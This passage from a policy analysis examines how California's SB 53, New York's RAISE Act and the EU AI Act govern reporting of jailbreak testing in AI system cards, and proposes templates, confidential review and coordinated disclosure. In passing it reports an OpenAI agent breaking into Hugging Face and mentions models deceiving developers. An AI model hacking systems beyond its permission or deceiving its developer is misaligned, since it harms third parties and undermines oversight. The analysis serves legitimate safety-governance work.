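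Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. But the law only asks for summaries, and leaving the testers' hours out of a summary from the start probably doesn't count as redaction, so the developer doesn't have to give a reason.

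SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company that said a biological jailbreak no longer worked, when it knew otherwise, could well be breaking the law. A case would be much harder to bring if every sentence in the card was true but the overall impression was too favourable. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. Legislators added that exemption to the bill and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

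A less obvious but possibly more useful provision requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using third parties to check their protections. If a developer promised in its framework that whoever found a serious jailbreak would retest the fix, California could fine it for breaking the promise. But this also gives developers a reason to promise as little as possible.

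Confidential reporting does not fill these gaps. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, but a jailbreak that testers find before release would not normally count, because the definition mostly requires actual harm, except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover even the incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

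The attorney general is nevertheless investigating the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Investigators can obtain documents that the public never sees, but this kind of investigation usually begins after something has gone wrong.

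As of July 2025, California's bill would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis. The audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so they would not necessarily have involved new attacks on the safeguards. New York's original bill also required outside auditors. Neither requirement became law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

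ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) describes this as a serious weakness. It cites California's expert report on frontier AI, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. The record of safeguard testing supports that view, since most of the missing information concerns whether anyone else checked the developer's claims.

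#### New York

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's rules, including the summaries, the grounds for redaction and the good-faith exemption. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. It also creates an office, funded by large developers, in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry out the law.

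The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. So it did not apply to any of the system cards from 2025 and 2026. The new office might eventually obtain more information than California does, because developers must file a disclosure statement with whatever information the office requires. The items the act itself lists for that statement concern ownership and contacts, not safety tests.

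Neither state does much to protect an outside tester who wants to report a concern. California's whistleblower rules cover a developer's employees who work on the risk of critical incidents, a group that would not normally include a contracted red team. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from their bill.

#### The European Union

European regulators are entitled to much more information, but most of it stays confidential. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they meet these duties, or they can comply in another way.

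A provider that follows the code must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model. The provider is exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if a proper search finds nobody suitable. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice the two weeks FAR.AI spent testing ChatGPT Agent. Evaluators must also have adequate access, including to a helpful-only model where appropriate, and the provider may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

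The developer must test how well its safeguards withstand jailbreaking, to the extent that its decision to release the model depends on those safeguards. It must send the results to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain how it ran the evaluations and what access and resources outside evaluators had. The AI Office must receive this report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer acts in good faith and supplies an interim report.

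For developers that follow the code, the AI Office may therefore already have much of the information missing from public system cards. But the code does not specifically require the person who found a jailbreak to retest the fix, so even the full report might not show whether they did.

The code also gives outside evaluators some control over their findings. Developers must send the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, while respecting existing confidentiality agreements and leaving the evaluators in control of publication. This should prevent a developer from publishing a report against the evaluator's wishes, but it does not clearly allow the evaluator to publish if its contract forbids it.

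Article 101 of the AI Act (reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 101*) allows fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in response to an official request. The word "incomplete" matters because accounts of safeguard tests more often omit information than make false statements. But this provision covers information supplied to the Commission, so an incomplete system card would not be punishable under it, though it might break another rule.

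The fines could be far larger than in America. The 3% limit exceeds €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million, and would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market. Unlike UK AISI, the Commission does not depend on developers' goodwill. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

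### What better reporting would cost

The simplest improvement would be for system cards to print or link to the tester's own account. This is feasible, since Anthropic printed a statement from UK AISI in the Fable 5 card and OpenAI linked to METR's capability report in the GPT-5.6 card.

The main drawback is the time this would take. Testers may still be attacking the system days before its release, and they would also have to write up their findings and check that nothing in them helps an attacker. They could publish an interim statement, as UK AISI did for Fable 5, but readers would then need a later update, and the September card for Fable 5.1 did not provide one. Developers would also lose some control over how the public sees their product at launch. A tester that fears losing access may soften its statement, so this remedy works best when the tester has a secure right to test.

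**A standard template.** A common set of fields would be cheap to fill in, because the developer and the tester already know most of the answers. An invented entry shows how little space it would take:

> Three testers worked for a total of 60 hours on the launch configuration. They could see classifier labels and were exempt from account bans. They found two universal jailbreaks. The developer deployed fixes on 3 July, and the same testers retested for six hours on 5 July. One jailbreak no longer worked, but a variant of the other still did.

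This would answer most of the questions that current system cards leave open, without revealing how the jailbreaks worked. The developer could hold back the last sentence until it had fixed the variant. If it left a field blank, it should have to give a reason, as SB 53 already requires for redactions.

The numbers could seem more comparable than they are. Sixty hours of work by beginners is a much weaker test than 60 hours by UK AISI, and a developer could pay for a long but undemanding test to get an impressive figure. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak.

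Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, so someone other than the developer has to review it confidentially. A reviewer could compare the full internal safeguards report with the public summary and state publicly whether the summary leaves out anything important. The EU's system comes closest to this, although the code doesn't require the AI Office to publish such a finding.

This would take more expert labour than the other remedies. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, and they have to cover many risks besides misuse. Keeping several companies' unredacted reports in one office would also create an attractive target for thieves. The public would still have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence, but the conclusion would at least not come from the developer.

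In ordinary software security, people who find a flaw often follow a practice called coordinated disclosure: they report the flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish an account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and UK AISI have supported applying part of this approach to AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They backed programmes that let the public report ways around the safeguards, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's bug bounties. They left open how public such programmes should be, so their support isn't a call to publish every jailbreak.

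The two bodies recommend setting a clear scope, searching internally for weaknesses before the programme opens, and making reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by using unique identifiers. Identifiers would also help public reporting, because readers could follow each finding from discovery to repair.

NCSC and UK AISI warned that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work. They also said that a developer needs good basic security first, and that having a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Companies still have to act on the reports they receive, and they may not do so. FAR.AI, for example, was told that a fix was "not on our roadmap".

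Publication deadlines are harder to set for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If one company fixes it in a week and another needs three months, publishing after a week exposes the second company's users. Waiting for the slowest company protects those users but removes much of the pressure on that company to hurry. A practical compromise would be to publish the date, severity and retest result on a fixed schedule and keep the method secret for longer.
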